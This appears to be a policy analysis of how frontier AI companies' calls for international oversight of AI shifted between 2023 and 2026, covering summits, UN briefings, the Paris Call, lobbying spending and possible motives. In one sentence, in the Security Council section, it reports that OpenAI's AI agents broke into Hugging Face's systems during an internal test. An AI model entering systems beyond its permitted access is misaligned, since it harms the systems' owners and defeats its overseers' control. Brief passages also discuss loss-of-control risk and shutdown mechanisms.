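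Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The EU can enforce the Act against Chinese developers that sell in Europe, but American and Chinese companies did not make a common set of promises under the code.

### What employees signed

Some employees of the same companies asked for more than their employers did. They were among more than 200 prominent people who called on governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened in New York. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, they asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

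The organisers did not propose a particular agency in the call. But someone would have to verify that companies kept to the limit, and enforcing it would require a penalty or the power to stop the work. To meet the request as written, a government would need at least the fourth step of oversight. The signatories also wanted the agreement to build on companies' existing voluntary commitments and enforce them, which would have given the promises made in Seoul the outside check they lacked. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

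The individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include at least 17 people at Google DeepMind, eight at Anthropic, four at OpenAI, two at Microsoft and one at Meta. Many of them work on safety, including Evan Hubinger, who led a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's methods for controlling its models, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. More senior signatories include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. These employees all signed as individuals. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed.

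A month later, a second statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none of them in leadership. It found no signatories at Meta or xAI.

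Fifteen people are a tiny share of these companies' staff, and safety researchers are the employees most likely to sign. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed, since it takes some courage to sign a call to ban what your employer is building. The lists show only that some people at the companies, including a few senior ones, still supported binding global limits.

Support for these calls extended beyond Western developers. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the superintelligence statement, and the company's founder, Jie Tang, signed the call for red lines. Neither can commit the Chinese government, but Zhang publicly endorsed a stricter limit than the head of any of the six American companies was willing to support that year.

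### Speakers and audiences

Microsoft and Anthropic made their clearest statements on international institutions in February, after the Paris summit. The table lists these statements alongside the later evidence.

| Speaker | Audience | What they supported or accepted | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's policy offices, March | Washington | Shared standards with allies | 1 |
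| Frontier Model Forum, March | Washington | Cooperation among testing institutes | 2 |
| Amodei, February | The public | International conversations, with enforcement by each country | Below 1 |
| Crampton for Microsoft, February | The public | A UN scientific panel | 3 |
| Hassabis, February to July | The public | Standards that include China, and a joint project like CERN | 1, or 4 if he still wanted an IAEA |
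| OpenAI, November | The public | Shared lab standards and coordination among agencies | 2 |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with xAI on safety only, July and August | Brussels | Supervision under the AI Act | 4, for models sold in the EU |
| Individual employees, September | Governments at the UN | Verifiable and enforceable red lines | 4, by implication |

Audience explains more of this than seniority does. Hassabis and Pichai, both chief executives in the same corporate group, took opposite positions at the same summit. In Washington, where the companies wanted contracts, chips policy and relief from state laws, none of them went beyond the second step. Some did when they addressed the public. They went furthest in Brussels, but the EU had already passed a law.

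Statements to different audiences are hard to compare because the speaker usually changes too. OpenAI offers the closest to a fair comparison. It wrote to the White House in March about beating China, and to the general public in November about reducing race dynamics and perhaps slowing down. But its systems improved during those eight months, so it may have become more worried. A change of mind cannot explain the difference between Google's submission to the White House and Hassabis's interviews, because the submission fell between two interviews in which he said that AI needed international rules.

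The statements also differ in how far they bound the companies. Hassabis risked little by telling an interviewer that he hoped for a CERN for AI, and OpenAI committed to nothing by describing coordination that might one day be necessary. Companies that signed the European code, however, took on duties that a regulator could hold them to. The code was therefore the only binding international supervision that these companies accepted in 2025. Most of them had not asked for it, and OpenAI had lobbied to soften the law behind it.

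## Did the companies call for an international body again in 2026?

OpenAI repeatedly called for an international body between February and September 2026. Its executives suggested an agency like the IAEA, a US-led body with China as a member, an organisation that could help slow development worldwide, and a forum to set standards for the leading labs. Anthropic wanted common ways to test models and the option of slowing down, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body. But OpenAI no longer spelled out the right to inspect developers that it had proposed in 2023. The US government opposed any new global body.

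### New Delhi and Washington

Altman again suggested a body like the IAEA on 19 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. He said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that such a body could coordinate the effort, according to AFP's account in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he also warned against concentrating AI in too few hands and predicted that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them.

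Coordinating regulation is a smaller job than the one the IAEA does. If Altman meant the comparison literally, he was asking for inspectors, the fourth of the five steps of oversight. If he meant only that governments should coordinate, the third step, a standing forum, would be enough. Either way, he was more definite than in 2024, when he called an IAEA for AI "just one potential model".

In May, hours before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a global body led by the US with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 proposal had not addressed whether China would belong. Lehane thought the US could use its lead in AI to create a governance system that made AI safer and more resilient. He said AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type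 of issues", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

Fourteen months earlier, Lehane had put China in the tier of countries that should have no access to American AI. In 2026 he still wanted the US to lead, but he now treated its lead as a bargaining position for reaching an agreement. But the remark committed OpenAI to little. He was answering a reporter's question, said only that China could "potentially participate", and did not specify what the body could make anyone do.

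Claims Journal compared such a body to the IAEA, to which China belongs. The US and China both accept IAEA safeguards only voluntarily, so an exact copy of the IAEA would include both countries but give no one the right to enter their AI laboratories.

### An organisation that could slow development

In early June both companies turned to recursive self-improvement and to what the world could do if AI began to develop too fast. Anthropic argued on 4 June that the option to slow or pause frontier development would be valuable, as *Scientific American* reported. It was not asking for an immediate halt. But the option is little use unless developers can tell whether their rivals have slowed down too, and to make it work, somebody would need much of the power in the fourth and fifth steps.

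Four days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body for the purpose. They wrote that it should eventually help the leading AI projects work together and so make a catastrophe less likely. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Slowing down would give society, and research on keeping AI systems under control, time to catch up. They thought such a body was necessary because the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape".

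This was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to the fifth step, an agency that can limit development, but it was much vaguer than the 2023 text. Altman and Pachocki did not say who would decide that a slowdown was needed or what evidence would justify one. They named no members and did not mention inspections, audits or penalties. An organisation that "makes it possible" to slow down might order developers to stop, or it might only host the meeting where governments agreed to stop them.

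They introduced the idea as something OpenAI had "long believed". OpenAI did support such an organisation in 2023, and in November 2025 it at least asked whether the whole field should slow down. But in 2025 neither Lehane's submission to Washington on the AI Action Plan nor Altman's Senate testimony mentioned such an organisation.

The same post set out a plan that makes a slowdown more likely to be needed. OpenAI's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and it expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research. Altman and Pachocki argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on safety. Their position is coherent if the automated researchers improve safety faster than they improve capability. If they don't, OpenAI will have sped up the process its proposed organisation is meant to restrain, perhaps before that organisation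 exists.

OpenAI also did some practical work at the lower steps that month. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can check. An inspector would need the same criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described a network of national institutions that would share methods and accept one another's evidence, which is the second step, cooperation among testing institutes. This work partly answers the objection Jack Clark of Anthropic had raised in 2023, that grand policy ideas fail without good measurement.

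### The US-led forum

Altman took a version of the idea to heads of state on 17 June, at the G7 summit in France. Over lunch, AI executives and leaders discussed an international forum, possibly led by the US, that could set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). An OpenAI official said that Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Hassabis was also there, and Anthropic sent executives to the summit.

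Altman published the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes its main provisions. The forum would do three things:

- establish accepted standards;
- provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks";
- make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

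The body would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models.

Making access conditional on following the rules gives countries a reason to join, which the 2023 proposal lacked. Ho and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023. The incentive would work best on countries that want to use American models and have no frontier developer of their own. It would do little to influence China, which has its own capable models, and even less to restrain OpenAI, since nobody can threaten a company with losing access to its own product. To govern the labs, an international body would need some other power over them, and the published quotations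 do not include one.

For this reason, the forum clearly reaches the third step but may not go further. SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question" and said it is harder for AI than for the bodies Altman cited as models, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train frontier models. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued that the G7 should accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if governments could enforce the resulting agreement.

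Other companies wanted different arrangements. Amodei preferred rules closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, and in June Anthropic proposed that the US government be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic was asking for a stronger US regulator while OpenAI said more about an international body, much as the two companies had divided in 2023. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body, with voluntary access at first. This was more modest than the audits he had thought might come "one day", but it again implied that oversight would get stronger over time.

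### OpenAI's September proposals

By September, OpenAI had already slowed some of its work on its own. In August it had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it wanted to strengthen its safeguards first, and that other research, training and products would continue. The two-week pause was short, but it required OpenAI to delay some of its own work, which most statements about international cooperation do not.

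On 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to advocate for compatible international approaches to measuring AI's capabilities, managing its risks and preserving human control. These approaches would also cover "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane wanted governments to set shared "safety bars" for this, and wrote that safety should take priority if developers could not meet them without slowing the growth of capability. He thought that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely.

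A safety bar differs from the fixed yearly rate of growth that OpenAI raised as a possibility in 2023. A fixed rate would slow developers whose systems were safe and still let dangerous systems advance at that rate. A bar depends on the evidence about a particular system, so it is easier to justify to a company that is ahead, but it is harder to apply while experts have no agreed test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

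Lehane did not propose an agency to enforce the bars. He wanted the US to adopt mandatory national rules first and other countries to follow with compatible ones, because he thought the US had to establish credible standards at home before it could lead abroad. His call for "independent verification" came in a passage about a public framework for American laboratories. Internationally, he proposed that countries agree on methods and limits, which each country would then apply itself.

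On 21 September, OpenAI gave more detail in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposed common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to fit national and international standards together. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the US to lead and the standards to cover recursive self-improvement. According to Curi's *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026), different countries' safety institutes would help set the standards, working through CAISI, the US testing centre. An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover problems that occur both in testing and after release.

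This plan reaches the second step. It was a large change from May 2025, when Altman told a Senate committee that he did not think the US needed NIST to set standards. Sixteen months later, OpenAI wanted CAISI, a centre inside NIST, to organise standards for the world. But CAISI was small, and the White House had already restricted what it could publish, so foreign governments would have reason to wonder whether the standards were CAISI's own or the White House's.

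In May, Lehane had wanted to include China, but China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes. A system built on that network would leave China out unless it made a separate arrangement with the US.

### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France called the meeting, which was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also spoke. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

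Altman said he largely agreed with Yoshua Bengio, who spoke before him. The main dangers he saw were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. He thought no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, this is stricter than anything in the 2023 proposal, because nobody can show that a new system carries no risk. But Altman did not say who would judge whether the case was strong enough, and if companies judge their own cases, the rule is only a voluntary commitment.

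His requests to governments were more limited. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could "compare evidence and verify compliance", in Stanciuc's words. He also asked for fast incident reporting and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about incidents. Verifying compliance is the closest he came to asking for inspection. Countries could do it by reading documents that companies supply or by sending experts to examine the models, but only sending experts would reach the fourth step.

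Amodei, appearing by video, asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. He also wanted them to work out how to verify what models can do, and to "establish common standards" for testing and for dealing with loss of control and misuse, ABC News reported. Clark, speaking for Anthropic at the Security Council in 2023, had asked mainly for investment in testing. Amodei kept that emphasis on measurement but added a specific prohibition for states to agree on. This was more than Anthropic had asked of the 2025 Paris summit, where Amodei wanted only "international conversations".

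Amodei told the Council that the risks were "ultimately bigger than any one company", and Altman told it that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Neither described an organisation that would make those decisions.

### The 2026 proposals and the 2023 text

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Inspection | Highest step |
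|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Inspect and audit developers, restrict deployment, possibly cap yearly growth in capability | Not specified | Yes | 5 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Coordinate regulation | Not reported | Implied by the IAEA comparison | 3, or 4 if the comparison is literal |
| Lehane, May 2026 | Global governance to make AI safer | US as leader, China as a member | Not reported | 3 |
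| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Coordinate leading AI efforts and make a slowdown possible | Not specified | Not mentioned | 5 in aim, with no stated means |
| Altman, July 2026 | Set standards, analyse risks, give access to those who follow the rules | US as leader, with governments and independent experts | Not reported | 3 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Common measurements, incident reporting and limits for slowing or stopping | National testing institutes, led by the US | Not reported | 2 |
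| Altman at the UN, September 2026 | Common standards and a way to verify compliance | All countries, by implication | Possible, but not described | 2, or 4 if outsiders examine models |
| Amodei at the UN, September 2026 | A ban on AI-built biological weapons, verification of capabilities, common tests | All countries, by implication | Possible, but not described | 2, or 4 if outsiders examine models |

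In 2026, OpenAI returned to its 2023 goal, but without most of the mechanisms for achieving it. Its international proposals had no equivalent of the earlier call to "inspect systems, require audits", although its blueprint for US law included yearly audits. The newer proposals did cover China, the reasons a country might join, accident reporting and the development of tests, all of which the 2023 proposal left out.

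The 2026 requests were also more immediate. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders wrote about superintelligence that might be ten years away, and exempted everything OpenAI was selling. By September 2026, Lehane was asking Congress to act before it adjourned, and some of OpenAI's requests applied to models already in use. Even if such requests are weak, they can burden a company more than strong ones about systems nobody has built.

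### Trump, China and the other governments

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the briefing, that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. According to ABC News, he said the US was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.

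This refusal damages OpenAI's proposals more than most others, because nearly all of them gave the US the leading role. OpenAI may have put the US in charge to make the idea acceptable in Washington. But a US-led body cannot start without the US, and the Security Council cannot impose one because the US has a veto there.

American leadership is also a problem for China. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", as quoted by ABC News. He urged countries to promote open-source models. China has a commercial reason to want this, because its leading developers give their models away, but its objection would apply to Altman's forum whatever the motive. To join, China would have to accept rules from its main competitor in return for access to American technology, which it does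 not need.

Other governments were more receptive. On 21 September, the same day that OpenAI published its standards proposal, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries represented, but the US, China, the UK and France were not on the original list.

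These leaders asked for more than OpenAI did that day. Their institution would have thresholds and a role in verification, which OpenAI had included in its 2023 proposal but left out of its latest one. But they only asked states to "explore" it, and none of the six companies is based in their countries, so they were proposing rules mainly for other countries' industries. Still, a company that wanted an international body could no longer say that governments had shown no interest. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that the UK would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

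### New models and an antitrust suit

OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing while they asked for restraint. Both had called for the industry to "pace the frontier" about a week before the Security Council met, and both released new models during that week, according to ABC News. Altman told the Council that beating competitors was no reason for rash decisions. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said. "We will do so in the future." Amodei also promised to slow down as much as safety required.

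A company can release a new model without breaking a promise to withhold dangerous ones, provided it has good evidence that the model is safe. But the release does show that the call for restraint had no immediate effect on the schedule. Altman's assurance also does not fit easily with the case he and Pachocki had made in June for an organisation to coordinate a slowdown. Such an organisation is less urgent if OpenAI can slow down whenever it needs to, and competitive incentives strong enough to make it necessary would also make voluntary restraint unreliable. The two statements are compatible only if companies can manage short pauses alone but not long ones. That is plausible, but Altman did not say it to the Council.

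Companies that tried to slow AI development together faced a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Nine days before the suit, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

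Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought that safety work did not have to wait for one. They could both be right, because sharing a testing method carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product. More ambitious agreements carry more risk. One option in OpenAI's 2023 proposal, for leading developers to agree to limit the growth of AI capability, is close to what the plaintiffs complained about.

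A government-run body would avoid much of this problem, because companies that obey the same public rule have not conspired, even if the rule slows all of them down. The suit therefore strengthens the argument for official oversight over private coordination, but it also makes executives more careful about what they say in support of either.

### The hotline and the Paris Call

The US did accept one narrow form of cooperation with China. On the weekend before the UN meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Curi. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described a possible hotline. The two governments agreed on a channel for incidents later that month.

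The channel resembles what Altman requested at the Security Council, but it is much less than a forum. It doesn't require either government to let the other examine a developer, or to accept a common rule about what developers may build. These limits probably made it possible, since a government has little to gain by breaking a promise to report accidents. The channel could still help a later agency, which would need states to tell each other what had gone wrong.

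France pursued a broader agreement in the autumn. President Macron said that around 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI labs, joined talks in Paris and online. He reported support for independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

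On 9 November the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacked means of enforcement. The Dutch government released the text the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, the signatories described the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone.

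Microsoft's signature is consistent with its support for the UN scientific panel in 2025. A promise to build a shutdown mechanism is more concrete than most of what the companies offered at earlier summits, but if a company controls the mechanism itself, no one else has the power to use it.

The positions of Meta and xAI are less clear, but neither did anything in 2026 comparable to OpenAI's campaign for an international forum. In May xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models, which is national oversight. The plaintiffs in the later suit counted xAI's successor among the companies whose leaders had publicly supported slowing down. Meta did not appear in CAISI's announcements and was not a defendant in the suit.

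Ten days after France published the Paris Call, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

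## Why did the companies' messages change?

No single cause explains the whole change. The companies' dependence on the US government best fits their tone in early 2025. But OpenAI had begun to revise its position in mid-2024, and in 2026 it called for an international body even though the president opposed one. OpenAI's growing concern about self-improving AI better explains the 2026 calls. Commercial interest explains much of what each company asked for, but it fits so many positions that it is hard to test. DeepSeek, staff changes and disappointment with international bodies explain less.

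Any explanation has to account for when the messages changed, how the companies differed, and what they said in 2026. The 2026 statements are the hardest to explain. OpenAI left a global body out of its requests to Washington in 2025, then campaigned for one in 2026. Trump was president in both years, so his being in office can't by itself explain the difference.

### The 2023 calls were about later systems

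OpenAI may never have changed its mind. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an authority for superintelligence, which they expected to need only "eventually", and they exempted the systems that existed then. Lehane's March 2025 submission was about what one government should do next, so someone could have written it while still agreeing with the entire earlier proposal.

If this account is right, we would expect OpenAI to have stayed quiet about the authority while its systems were weak and returned to it as they became more dangerous. That is roughly what happened. OpenAI returned to the idea of a slowdown in November 2025, and in 2026 it worried most about recursive self-improvement. This account is also the nearest thing to an explanation that OpenAI has given, because Altman and Pachocki presented their international organisation as a long-held aim.

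But the 2023 plan had earlier stages, and OpenAI did not follow them. National rules were to come before the international authority, yet in 2025 the company asked for relief from state rules without proposing binding federal ones. The dangerous systems were closer by 2026, so its demands should have been at least as strong as in 2023, but they no longer spelled out a right to inspect.

OpenAI's use of the word "democratic" changed too. In the 2023 post, OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and wanted people around the world to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It did not know how to arrange this but planned to experiment. By 2025 Lehane was using "democratic AI" to mean AI from the US and its allies, regardless of who controls it.

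*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's published texts, found that "safety" became steadily more established in the company's vocabulary. This fits the idea of continuity only loosely, because a company can write about safety more often while asking for less supervision. Word counts can also mislead. The study found that use of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI's researchers mostly meant a technical concept in machine learning rather than government policy.

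This explanation also fits Hassabis, who had always placed audits last in a sequence of steps. It doesn't explain the changes at Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, which had never asked for a global inspectorate.

### The companies followed the government in power

Frontier AI companies depend on Washington for data centre permits, access to chips, contracts and, increasingly, permission to sell. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Companies in this position have a strong reason to tell officials what they want to hear. Senators from both parties were receptive to regulation in 2023, but the Trump administration that took office in 2025 was not.

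Considerable evidence from 2025 supports this explanation. Altman appeared with Trump the day after the inauguration, when OpenAI was seeking White House support for Stargate, its plan for a huge network of data centres. Brockman and his wife later gave $25 million to the president's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, Meyer (2025) saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in OpenAI's request for easier government contracts as a reward for joining its voluntary scheme. Lehane nearly admitted the connection when he told Axios in March 2025 that OpenAI's work was converging with the administration's direction.

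Even Anthropic, which disagreed with the administration most openly, tried to stay on good terms with it. In July 2025 it accepted a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it offered its products to all three branches of government for $1. That autumn David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, attacked the company over an essay by Jack Clark about the dangers of AI. Amodei responded with a post stressing Anthropic's cooperation with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

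The timing gives less support to the idea that Trump's election caused the change. Altman backed away from the IAEA model and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, while Biden was still president. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, sentence by sentence, and scored each text for how far it treated technology as the answer to social problems. Five of the seven became more favourable to technology between their earlier and later texts. Amodei was one of the clearest cases, and he published his later text, *Machines of Loving Grace*, a month before Trump won the election.

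The study has only two texts per author, though, so differences between them may reflect the occasion as much as the date. Amodei's earlier text was his remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which would have sounded cautious in any year, and his later one was an essay about the good that AI could do. Both of Altman's texts date from 2024, so the study has no comparison of his views before and after the change.

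The differences between companies are a bigger problem for this explanation. All six dealt with the same administration, but Anthropic opposed the ban on state AI laws and Microsoft supported a UN panel. In 2026 several of them went against the president directly. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September, a day after Trump rejected global regulation. Six days later Amodei and Brockman had lunch with Trump at the White House, and Trump told reporters that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the resulting accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft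 still signed the Paris Call in November.

A weaker version of the explanation still holds. The companies adapted their messages to their audiences, and OpenAI put the US in charge of nearly every body it proposed. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 AI companies faced criticism from both parties and a real prospect of regulation. The companies may also have been preparing for a Democratic Congress if the polls led them to expect one. But Altman had revived the comparison with the IAEA in February, nine months before the election, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

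### DeepSeek made the Chinese threat real

Before January 2025, an American executive could assume that the US had time to build institutions. The release of DeepSeek's R1 that month suggested that the US had only months to do so. On this account, OpenAI changed its advice because it learned that a slowdown might give China the lead.

Most of the change came before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which counts against R1 as the main cause. OpenAI had published its blueprint for winning the race a week before the release, and Altman had published his article about a US-led coalition six months before it. Amodei did not describe R1 as a shock, and he had already wanted tighter export controls.

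The companies also drew opposite conclusions about how to respond to the same rival. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, which put it at odds with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*).

Chinese developers were still strong competitors in 2026, but by then Lehane was willing to accept China as a member of a global body, so the same rivalry had become a reason to negotiate. DeepSeek gave the March 2025 submissions much of their urgency and probably made the case for racing more persuasive in Washington, but it did not start the change.

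### Commercial stakes and lobbying grew

OpenAI and Anthropic had far more to lose in 2025 than in 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. A company spending this much can't easily accept a rule that might delay a product by six months, and it can afford to hire people to argue against such a rule.

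Mandatory federal lobbying disclosures show how quickly the two newer companies caught up. OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Longterm Wiki puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at $280,000, while the Washington Examiner puts it at $210,000. The table gives spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
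|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 (for its parent, Alphabet) | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about 11 times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. Both then set new quarterly records at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta still spent far more than either, with another $5.9 million in the third quarter. Alphabet had 111 lobbyists that spring and Meta had 86, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

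The AI industry has spent less on lobbying than on political donations. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is over ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to mid-2026. The centre thinks the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to fend off regulation.

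These figures don't show which side a company took. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and that it lobbied on the bill containing the ban on state AI laws, among other subjects. Anthropic opposed the ban, while Meta, which also lobbied heavily, supported it. Microsoft's spending stayed nearly flat during the years when its position on international bodies changed most.

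Lobbying grew alongside calls for more oversight as well as calls for less, so its timing doesn't neatly match the change in the companies' messages either. The number of clients whose lobbyists reported working on AI tripled in 2023, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying*, when Altman was asking for licences and an international authority. Spending was higher still in 2026, when he was asking for an international forum.

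### Did both messages serve the companies?

Critics of the industry offer a better version of the commercial explanation, arguing that the companies' interests stayed the same and only the convenient message changed. In their account, calling for strict rules on future systems in 2023 did OpenAI no harm, made it look responsible and might have kept competitors out. By 2025 states were writing rules for systems OpenAI was about to sell, so it cited China and asked for relief.

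Economic research supports the first half of this argument. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that companies might lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power because these raise the cost of entering the market. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a large company can spread it over more sales than a small one. The paper mentioned analysts who suspected this was why Pichai had praised the EU's privacy law as a template for AI rules.

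OpenAI's 2023 proposal fits the theory only partly. It exempted smaller developers and open-source projects from licences and audits, which would be odd if the aim was to burden them. But a threshold set just above existing systems would have subjected new companies to inspection once they grew enough to threaten the leaders. Whether that is a barrier or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous the systems above the threshold are.

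The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI policy is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulators, because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more about it than officials do. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to these companies, which have a stake in the answer. The argument applies equally to OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 proposals, and also to its 2026 plan for CAISI to develop tests together with the companies it would be testing.

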